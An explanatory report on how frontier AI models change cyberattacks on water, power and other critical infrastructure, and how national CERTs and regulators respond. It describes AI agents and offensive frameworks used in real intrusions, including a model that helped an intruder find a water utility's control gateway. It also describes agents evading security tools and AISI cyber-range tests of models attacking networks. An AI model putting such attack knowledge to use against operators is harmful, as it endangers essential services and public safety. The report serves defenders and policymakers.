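# Frontier AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure: the threat and the national response

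## What counts as critical information infrastructure and who defends it

Critical information infrastructure (CII) means the computer systems whose loss would seriously harm essential services such as power, water, health care, transport, banking or telecoms. Operators are the utilities, companies and public bodies that run critical infrastructure. Most countries also have a national computer emergency response team (CERT), which warns of cyber threats and coordinates the response to incidents. Operators and CERTs face a harder task now that the most capable AI models can find software flaws and write tools to exploit them.

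### The computers behind a water supply

A water utility usually treats water in a few central plants and pumps it through pipes spread over a wide area. *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (McCarthy, Stea and Faatz, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the typical layout of the control system. A primary control station holds the servers and a store of past readings that managers consult. Each treatment centre has its own control station, where staff follow the process on screens. Remote stations monitor pumps and pipes and report over a wide-area network. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers placed next to the equipment, directly control pumps, valves and switches.

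A PLC works in a loop. A sensor reports the water level in a tank, the PLC compares the reading with a target that staff have set, and if the level is too low it starts a pump. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system oversees the PLCs. It collects readings from every site (every 5 or 60 seconds, in NIST's example), displays them in the control room, raises alarms and sends new targets to the controllers.

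Engineers call the computers that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT). Information technology (IT) handles office work, which in a water utility includes customer billing and email. If billing fails, invoices go out late, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns that an attacker who manipulates the OT could interrupt treatment, damage pumps and valves, or push chemicals to hazardous levels. After an Iran-affiliated group hacked a Pennsylvania water system in November 2023, workers had to halt pumping at one station and run the system by hand, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office.

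OT used to be hard to reach from outside because it ran on specialised equipment with no link to the internet. Utilities then connected it because a small crew can look after a large network remotely and ordinary network equipment is cheap. This makes the boundary between the office and control networks very important. NIST recommends a buffer between them, called a demilitarised zone, so that no traffic passes directly from one to the other. If a manager wants yesterday's pumping figures, the control network sends a copy to a server in the buffer and the manager reads it there. Staff should also have separate accounts for each network, so that a password stolen from the office does not give access to the plant's controls.

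Many utilities fall short of this. McCarthy and colleagues list common failings, including networks on which any machine can reach any other, broad remote access for suppliers, unchanged default passwords, and no manual way to disconnect the control system.

### How Singapore, the EU and the United States draw the line

Singapore's Commissioner of Cybersecurity may designate an individual computer system as critical information infrastructure (CII) if it is necessary for the continuous delivery of an essential service and its loss would have "a debilitating effect" on the availability of that service, according to the text reproduced by Legal Wires. The system must also be at least partly in Singapore. Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) names PLCs and SCADA systems in its definition of a computer system, so the law clearly applies to industrial control systems. Officials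 identified 11 sectors with CII and worked with a lead agency in each to identify the essential services. They keep the list of systems and owners secret for national security reasons, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Act* page.

One weakness of designating systems is that providers increasingly depend on computers they do not own. Since 31 October 2025, the Commissioner has been able to make a provider responsible for the security of CII owned by a third party, whether in Singapore or abroad, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Cybersecurity Act 2018* explains.

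The European Union regulates organisations through its NIS2 Directive of 2022, which applies to medium-sized and larger entities in listed sectors, including drinking water and waste water. The threshold is usually 50 staff, or turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million, though some smaller bodies are also covered. Covered entities must manage the risks to all the networks and systems they use for their work. A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, required member states to name their most critical entities by July 2026, and those fall under NIS2 whatever their size.

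The United States defines critical infrastructure broadly and imposes uneven duties. A 2001 law defines it as any system or asset, physical or virtual, that is "so vital to the United States" that its loss would be debilitating for security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes officials' attempts to list these assets. A national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York entered each subway station separately. By May 2021, a much stricter list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier, but some of the people it was meant to help still told auditors that it was of little use.

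Partly for that reason, federal policy has moved towards protecting functions, such as supplying water, as well as particular facilities. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 also ordered a list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure would cause cascading national harm. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *CISA in the Drivers Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* notes that this list, like Singapore's, is not public.

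These choices would affect the same waterworks differently. Singapore's Commissioner might designate its control system but not its billing system. In the EU, a utility with 60 staff would have duties covering both. In the United States, the utility belongs to one of 16 critical sectors whatever its size, but that alone requires little of it. Hinchman describes the federal effort on water cybersecurity as voluntary, and EPA has told auditors that wastewater systems and small drinking water systems are not required even to assess their cyber risks.

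### From flaw to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker can use. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds one in the software of a PLC reports it privately to the maker, sometimes through a national CERT, and delays publication while the maker writes a patch, which is code that corrects the flaw. The maker then releases the patch and publishes the flaw under a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. Operators test the patch and install it.

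An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. If attackers have an exploit before the maker has a patch, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Even after the patch is released, attackers can study it to work out what it corrects, then attack machines that have not yet installed it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned in April that attackers using AI could weaponise a newly published flaw within hours.

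An office can often patch overnight. A treatment plant usually cannot, and NIST gives several reasons:

- Equipment lasts 10 to 15 years or longer, against three to five for office computers. Much of it runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches, and McCarthy and colleagues mention PLCs that cannot take updates beyond a certain version.
- The process runs continuously. Operators have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and restarting a machine, the routine cure in an office, can interrupt the service.
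- A patch can do harm. It may change how the operating system works with the control software, so that the controller loses some of its functions. Both the supplier and the operator therefore need to test it first, ideally on a system that is not in use.

NIST concludes that an operator should install patches during planned outages and limit the vulnerable machine's exposure by other means until then. Some of the newer advice on AI is hard to reconcile with this. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* tells organisations to schedule more frequent outages and spend less time testing patches. This is sensible for email servers, but in a plant, less testing reduces a security risk by adding a safety risk, which NIST warns can be greater. A national team that passes on the advice to patch faster needs to say which machines it means. NIST began revising its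 guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

### What a national CERT does, and what it cannot do

A national CERT has four main jobs. It warns operators through public advisories and private notices to those at risk. Canada's Cyber Centre, for example, runs a subscription service that notifies organisations of vulnerabilities, compromised systems and malware infections. The CERT also coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities when a researcher cannot reach a maker, or when one flaw affects many makers' products. It helps victims during an incident, such as by analysing malicious software and advising on how to remove the intruder. And it exchanges information with its counterparts abroad, because the server that controls an attack is often in a different country from the victim. Teams do this bilaterally and through networks such as FIRST, the global forum of incident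 response teams, and AfricaCERT.

A CERT's powers are usually much narrower than its responsibilities. It typically cannot order a private utility to install a patch or disconnect a plant, and it cannot prosecute anyone. It also does not regulate AI developers, so if it learns that an attacker is using a particular model, it can only ask the developer to act.

One argument for keeping a CERT weak in this way is that operators may speak more freely about a breach to a body that cannot fine them. But a CERT that relies on goodwill learns only what operators choose to report. Congress tried to close that gap in 2022 with a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents. The responsible agency proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and was still gathering comments on it in early 2026. Hinchman told Congress in May that the full scope of incidents in the water sector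 was unknown.

Several other bodies work alongside the emergency team, and countries divide the tasks among them in different ways.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore | Togo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency team | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | SingCERT | CERT.tg |
| Where it sits | Department of Homeland Security | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Cyber Security Agency (CSA) | Cyber Defense Africa, a joint venture of the state and the Polish firm Asseco |
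| Who sets binding rules for operators | Sector regulators, where Congress has given them the power | Sector regulators | CSA's Commissioner, alongside sector regulators | ANCy, the national cybersecurity agency |
| Who investigates crimes | FBI and other police | National Crime Agency and police forces | Singapore Police Force | National police and gendarmerie |

CISA and the NCSC are wider cyber agencies that do the work of a CERT among other things. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies but has no such general power over a town's waterworks. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* lists its tasks as national coordinator, which are to assess risks, identify important entities and recommend measures. In Singapore, the emergency team and the Commissioner belong to the same agency, CSA, so those who give advice work next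 to those who can make it compulsory. CSA has used both advice and compulsion in 2026. Togo bought in skills that a small state would struggle to build quickly. Cyber Defense Africa runs its emergency team, while a public agency still makes the rules.

These bodies also have different priorities in the same incident. A sector regulator wants to know whether the utility broke a rule. The police want evidence preserved, which can delay repairs to the machines that hold it. An intelligence service may prefer to watch the intruder for longer, and may keep a vulnerability secret for use in its own operations. The CERT's priority is to restore the service and warn other potential victims. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which gives it access to secret intelligence on attackers, but also means that GCHQ has to settle some of these conflicts internally, where outsiders cannot see how it weighs them.

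A national team's staff and services matter as well as its legal mandate, because a team that can only persuade operators gets much of its influence from the help it offers. In the United States, that help has been shrinking. CISA has ended six free security assessments for operators, Geller (2026) reported in September in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*. The head of the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, blamed "severe budget cuts". For 2027 the administration has requested about 65 percent less than in 2026 for the part of CISA that works with operators and sector agencies, according to Hinchman. The administration also abolished the legal framework for confidential talks between government and operators in 2025 and proposed a replacement only in July 2026, according to Geller (2026) in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security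 framework*. CISA has since given itself a year to review its services while it rebuilds from staff cuts, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

### Frontier models and the institutes that test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Within a year it is ordinary, and its abilities become cheaper and easier to obtain. Cyber agencies care about these models because skill in reading and writing code carries over to finding flaws in it. CSA's advisory says they can analyse large bodies of code, spot subtle logic errors and suggest repairs, and can cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. The same speed helps software makers fix flaws.

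An agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person directing each one, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. The model proposes an action, such as running a program. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next action. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) count agents as part of frontier AI and point out that operators of critical infrastructure are also adopting them, often faster than the operators can check them. An agent in a utility's network may therefore belong to the utility, a supplier or an intruder.

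Some developers keep their models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and close an attacker's account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machines. This helps defenders, because a utility can use such a model without sending sensitive network plans to an outside company. But the developer cannot see what an attacker does with a downloaded copy or take the copy back, and a skilled user can train away its safeguards. In some incidents, therefore, no developer will have logs to share with a CERT.

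AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Britain founded the first in 2023, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), previously the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST. Both have relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers for early access to models. They sometimes test models on a cyber range, a simulated network where staff can try attacks safely. The institutes do not run emergency response for utilities, so a waterworks benefits from their findings mainly when a national cyber agency turns them into advice.

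## How an attack reaches essential services and where AI models help

To cut off a town's water through a cyberattack, an attacker usually has to choose a target, get into its office network, move through that network and find a way into the operational technology (OT) that controls the pumps. The attacker then has to work out how the plant runs and disrupt it, and must stay hidden throughout. AI models already help a great deal with the stages that involve ordinary computers, but so far they help less with those that involve pumps, turbines and safety systems.

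### Two routes to the controls

The long route to a company's control systems starts in its office network. In 2015, staff at Ukrainian electricity companies opened infected email attachments, and the attackers spent months in the office networks collecting passwords, including those engineers used to reach the control systems remotely. On 23 December they took over operators' screens at three companies and opened circuit breakers, which cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours.

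Some organisations leave a programmable logic controller (PLC) open to the internet, so an attacker can reach it directly without going through the office network. The attacker can then connect using the engineering software that the manufacturer sells to its customers. Iranian-affiliated attackers have disrupted US controllers in this way since at least March 2026, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They copied the project files, which contain the controller's program, then altered or deleted parts of the program and falsified the readings on operators' screens. The victims included water, energy and local government bodies, and a few suffered disruption and financial loss. The campaign that reached the Pennsylvania waterworks in 2023 also used internet-exposed PLCs and compromised at least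 75 devices.

An intruder on the long route passes through many machines where a defender might detect the attack. On the short route, the only place to detect it may be the controller, which few utilities monitor closely. The short route also requires so little skill that an AI model helps less, but attackers still use AI there. In August, NSA (2026) and partner agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs.

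### From the office network to the plant

Small utilities used to be partly protected by their size, because a team that could break into a bank had little reason to spend weeks on a town's waterworks. AI agents change this because they can probe many organisations at once. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), Google's head of threat intelligence told Congress that the company had seen a group with suspected links to China use an agent that mapped Asian technology firms and chose which tool to use next. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the same hearing that thinly defended operators in water, energy and health care will probably become worth attacking as automation improves. At this stage, a utility's best protection is to have few systems that outsiders can find.

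To get in, attackers need a stolen password, a deceived employee or a working exploit. Models can write phishing emails tailored to each recipient and keep sending them for weeks, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns. They can also write exploits, the most common way in among the intrusions Google sees. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that AI does not yet create access where an organisation's basic security is sound, because the campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. That describes most attacks well, but models can do more. Joyce reported that criminals had used a model to find and weaponise a zero-day, which Google and the software's maker fixed before the criminals could use it on a mass scale as planned. Installing every patch does not protect a utility from a zero-day, so it needs further barriers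 behind the first one.

Once inside, the intruder collects passwords and moves from machine to machine, which used to take experienced people days or weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a human expert would need about 20 hours to cross a simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps, and that by July 2026 the strongest models completed it in most attempts. They also cite a March estimate from the UK's NCSC that one full automated attempt on a simulated company costs about £65. One expert would need 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to cross 100 such networks. A hundred automated attempts would cost about £6,500 and could run at the same time, and although many would fail, the attacker may need only one to succeed.

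According to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026), Italy's cybersecurity agency has described an attack system made up of six AI agents. One assigned tasks and checked the results, while the other five gathered information, mapped targets, found vulnerabilities, broke in and kept the access open. The agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours and used the first compromised machine to reach others that had no direct internet connection. Dividing the network into segments and giving each account only the access it needs still slows this kind of intruder.

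The attacker must next find the machines that connect the office network to the plant. Someone who knows only office computing may overlook them, because a gateway to the control system can look like any other internal web page. AI models have learned enough from industrial documentation to recognise one. In an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, Anthropic's Claude identified such a gateway within hours but could not guess its password, according to *AI in the Breach* by the industrial security firm Dragos. The guesses included default passwords, so the intruder might have got in if the factory password had been left unchanged. Dragos found that the attacker had shown no real knowledge of operational technology (OT). Claude supplied that knowledge and also cut the time needed to build intrusion tools from days or weeks to hours.

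### Why disruption is easier than lasting damage

An attacker needs more than access to a programmable logic controller (PLC) to control a plant. A PLC stores its readings and commands as values, and the attacker has to learn which value controls which piece of equipment. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same pump command may have a readable name on one PLC and only a number on another. Even the right change may not last. If an attacker switches on a pump to overfill a tank, the PLC reads on its next cycle that the tank is full and switches the pump off again.

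Zhou and colleagues gave AI agents network access to commercial programmable logic controllers connected to simulated processes. The agents sustained the intended physical effect in 75 of 240 attempts. In another 62, they changed a relevant value but could not sustain the effect. A model can explain an industrial protocol and write software that uses it, but Thapa and colleagues found in their review that an attack still depends on knowledge of the target site and its safety constraints. Little of that knowledge is public.

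Intruders can weaken this barrier, however, by stealing the knowledge they lack. Engineering drawings are often stored on the office network, and the Iranian-affiliated attackers copied the program from the controller itself. An AI model can then help intruders interpret what they stole. Utilities should therefore protect plant documents as carefully as they protect passwords.

Disruption takes much less of this knowledge. An attacker can open a breaker, lock staff out of their screens or erase office computers without understanding the process in depth. Operators can often recover by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015 when they drove to substations and closed the breakers. To cause lasting damage, an attacker must keep equipment running outside its limits until it breaks, without staff noticing or the safety system acting. In hazardous plants, that system is often a separate controller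 that shuts the process down if pressure or temperature goes too high.

Three earlier attacks show what it took to attempt physical damage:

- **Stuxnet**, discovered in 2010, was a worm that changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Its builders, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, used several zero-days and knew the exact equipment at the site.
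- **The second Ukrainian grid attack**, in December 2016, used malware that could speak the grid's own protocols. It cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Analysts later concluded that it also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. That part failed.
- **Triton**, in 2017, went after the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The intruders had been in the company's networks for years, but their code caused a fault, the safety system shut the plant down, and the investigation exposed them.

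Two of these three attempts failed to cause lasting damage, even though well-resourced state teams carried them out. They failed because the attackers got details of the target equipment wrong, which is hard to avoid without a copy to practise on. AI may shorten the preparation, but an attacker would still want to test on the same hardware.

The 2026 campaign in the United States suggests that some plants are easier to attack. The FBI found that the attackers had disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning to staff. At one victim, they kept the working program and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. If a utility runs its alarms and shutdowns on the same controller as its pumps, an attacker who can rewrite the pump program can rewrite the safeguards too. An attacker can't disable a separate safety controller or a mechanical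 relief valve just by rewriting the pump program.

Attackers who want to stay hidden in a plant have to deceive the people who watch it, so both Stuxnet's makers and the 2026 attackers falsified operators' readings. On an office network, they have to avoid security software, and agents have had mixed success at this. The NCSC judged in March that attacks run by models were noisy and fairly easy to detect, but the Italian agency has since seen agents write new malicious code during an attack to get past security tools. Noise matters little to an extortionist who needs only a few hours, but a state that wants to keep its access for years may have to make its agents work more slowly.

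### What AI changes for novices, criminals and states

Much of the recent activity involves agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents run hacking tools through several stages of an attack. Developers originally built them for authorised security tests. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous US incidents, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA says the frameworks add speed and scale but no new techniques. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC likewise said in November that they gave "the typical threat actor" no new capability.

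Italy's agency says the frameworks give inexperienced attackers power and reach they rarely had before. That can be true even if the techniques are old, because they may be new to the attackers using them.

Novices mainly gain skill from AI models, but that gain is still incomplete. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors, and offering to work for free, because they cannot run the free frameworks by themselves. He is watching for hosted services that would do the work for a fee. If those appear, the number of capable attackers could rise quickly without any advance in the models. A novice who reaches an exposed PLC may also do more harm than intended if they do not understand the process it controls.

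AI lets criminal groups that already know how to break in and extort work on more victims at once. In one case this year, attackers using AI agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. These groups can skip the hardest stages of an attack on essential services, because they do not need to understand how a pipeline works to stop it. In 2021, ransomware hit the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, and the company shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution.

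States already had skilled people and time, so AI models mostly help them work faster and more broadly. Joyce described a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits and built a larger arsenal than it could practically have managed by hand. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a model for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a 2025 espionage campaign, although the model invented some results and people had to check them. States can also combine a model's work with their own engineers and test equipment, so they remain the most likely source of an attack that does lasting damage.

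It is unclear which of these groups will benefit most. Criminals and novices probably add most to the number of incidents a national CERT handles, while states still account for most of the risk of a disaster. The agencies' reassurance about familiar techniques may also soon be out of date. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published a week after its November statement, warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

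### Shared suppliers and failures that spread

An attacker can also reach many operators through one supplier. A maintenance company may have remote access to dozens of waterworks, and thousands of products may contain the same free software component. AI models make this route more attractive because they can search the component's code for flaws, and an attacker can exploit a single flaw in many products. To reduce the risk from suppliers, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to audit and restrict their vendors' remote access.

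AI products have created new suppliers to attack. Joyce described a criminal group that claimed to have compromised popular code repositories. That attack could expose the secret keys that companies use to connect to AI services, and thieves could use those keys to get further into the companies' systems. If several grid operators depend on the same model or data source, a single compromise could also mislead all of them. Thapa and colleagues describe how a corrupted forecast might lead an operator to dispatch too little power, which could trip protective relays and cause outages in several systems.

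Failures also spread through physical dependence. Water pumps need electricity, as do mobile phone masts once their batteries run down, and repair crews need phones to coordinate. An attacker who disrupts the grid therefore affects other services without breaking into them. There are few well-documented cases in which AI caused or accelerated such a cascade. Thapa and colleagues had only 23 sources on failures that spread between systems, compared with 157 on the abilities of attackers and defenders. A CERT can still map these dependencies now, because failures caused by a flood or an equipment fault would spread in much the same way.

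### Does AI favour attackers?

The argument that AI helps attackers more than defenders starts from the consequences of mistakes. An attacker's agent that fails at 99 utilities and gets into one has succeeded, while a utility that lets an agent reconfigure a live control network may not be able to tolerate a single error. Thapa and colleagues similarly argue that attackers can use AI opportunistically, while defenders have to meet requirements on safety, false alarms and accountability. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, though it describes much that they can do with it.

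This argument depends on three premises. The first is that attackers can obtain capable models, and the evidence for this is strong. The NCSC points to cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones, and Joyce adds that criminals have found vulnerabilities with older models by building better software around them. The second is that weaknesses stay open for longer than attackers need to exploit them. This is often true in OT, where a patch may have to wait for a planned outage. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* statement also attributes long-standing weaknesses in British organisations to "tech on the cheap". The third is that break-ins lead to serious harm. They clearly do through data theft and extortion, but it is much less certain that they lead to physical damage.

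Defenders have some advantages because they own the systems. They have the network plans and can give a model their configuration files, while an outsider has to guess how the network is set up. They can run test attacks without hiding them and redesign the network if one succeeds. They may also get the best models first. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give selected defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities.

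That reply has premises of its own, and small utilities often fail to meet them:

- **Access.** In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide for a time. Government users in allied countries lost them without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. A CERT outside the United States cannot assume that it will have the best model when it needs it.
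- **Repair.** Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it. Jack Cable, who runs a company that secures AI-written code, told the June hearing that only 6 percent of more than 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed were fixed by late May.
- **Staff and money.** CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends open-source tools, funds and technical help for municipal water systems and electric utilities. Without such help, many could not act on what a model found.

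*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that the balance between attackers and defenders is not predetermined and will vary between tools. It also varies between targets. A large software company can meet all the conditions that the defenders' case depends on, because it controls its code, employs engineers and can release a fix quickly. A small waterworks with a 15-year-old controller and no security staff meets almost none of them.

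The waterworks has cheap defences that work whether attackers or defenders have the better AI model. It can take the controller off the open internet, which closes the short route for both novice and state attackers. The FBI also advises owners of Rockwell controllers to set the physical switch on the device to "run", which blocks remote changes to its program unless someone at the plant turns the switch back.

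## Testing how well current models can attack infrastructure

Researchers measure a model's ability to attack by giving it hacking tools, a goal and a simulated network, then recording how far it gets without help. Britain's AISI has tracked this ability since 2023. In April 2026 no model could finish AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. By December two models had taken over a much better protected company network in every run they completed. Nobody defended these networks during the tests, so a national CERT has to judge how far the results apply to utilities with and without security staff.

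### A company network and an industrial control system

AISI runs its longer tests on cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It starts with surveying the network and ends with controlling all of it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. "Cooling Tower" imitates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps, some of them on ordinary office-type computers. On both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and the designers have left a chain of weaknesses that leads to the goal.

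*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. A token is a word or part of a word, and the budget limits how much the model can read and write during an attempt.

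Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. This gain required more money but no extra skill from the person running the model. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but by the study's estimate those steps would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps, and none got beyond three.

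Whether a model fails a test can depend on its token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10. A tester who stops early to save money may therefore report that a model can't do a task that it would complete for an attacker who let it run longer.

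### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Neither model completed Cooling Tower. AISI warned against concluding from this that frontier models could not yet attack industrial systems, because Mythos Preview had got stuck on the IT part of the range. The test had therefore barely measured its ability to handle operational technology.

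AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be luck, since the model had only ten attempts each time. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to chance, because no model had completed that range before and this one did so three times within weeks of the April tests. The model's name stayed the same between tests, so a CERT that files results under a model's name should also record the version and the date.

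### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI built harder ranges once models could finish the early ones. The hardest is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Despite its name, it imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so results from it are not direct evidence about attacks on pumps or turbines. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The range has separate corporate, management and research networks, protected internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on its machines. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research network, and the builders did not plant a route to it.

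On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gave the totals as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

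Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, sets out the limits of the result. Some of them made the models' task easier than AISI intended:

- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation.
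- The machines lacked patches issued since September 2026.
- The security software ran automatically, and no person or AI system investigated its alerts or responded to them.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, as it does when testing the limits of what a model can do. A member of the public would have had to get past those safeguards.

The router is the most serious of these problems, because it removed a barrier that the models should have had to cross. It does not fully explain the result, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same range despite the mistake. Real networks contain such mistakes too, and attackers usually learn of them before operators do. The lack of anyone to respond limits the result more, since it gave the models many hours to experiment undisturbed.

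OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. According to Constantin, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

An outside test of GPT-6 Astra in September had more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in all the simulated network attacks, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52 percent on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty, so a CERT needs to know which protections were running before it compares tests against hardened targets. The flat evasion score also suggests that these models have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden. AISI's ranges would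 not reveal that difference because they do not penalize noisy attacks.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also measures progress by a model's cyber time horizon. It tests each model on a set of short hacking tasks, each rated by how long a human expert would need to complete it. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. The horizon is the length of task, in expert time rather than the model's own, at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

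The doubling time is the number of months the best models' horizon takes to double. In November 2025, AISI estimated it at 8 months. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. If the doubling time is T months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of 2^(12/T), which is about 2.8 for 8 months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one.

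Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because the test had too few tasks that were hard for these models. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, but this cap understates what recent models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

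The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disputes that there was a jump. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress in June that the latest models continued a long trend. Part of his evidence is that researchers predicted in early 2025 that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would be 87 percent in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent in early 2026, and Mythos reached 93. He also traces AI's discovery of previously unknown flaws, from one in a widely used database in 2024 to 15 found by Berkeley researchers and about 20 found by Google in 2025.

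This evidence supports his claim that governments had ample warning, but it is weaker on the speed of progress. A score capped at 100 percent can't show much improvement from 80. The counts of flaws come from different teams searching different software, so they don't establish a rate. AISI's measure is a better guide to speed because it uses the same tasks and budget for each model, although few difficult tasks remain. AISI's staff also misjudged the pace. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

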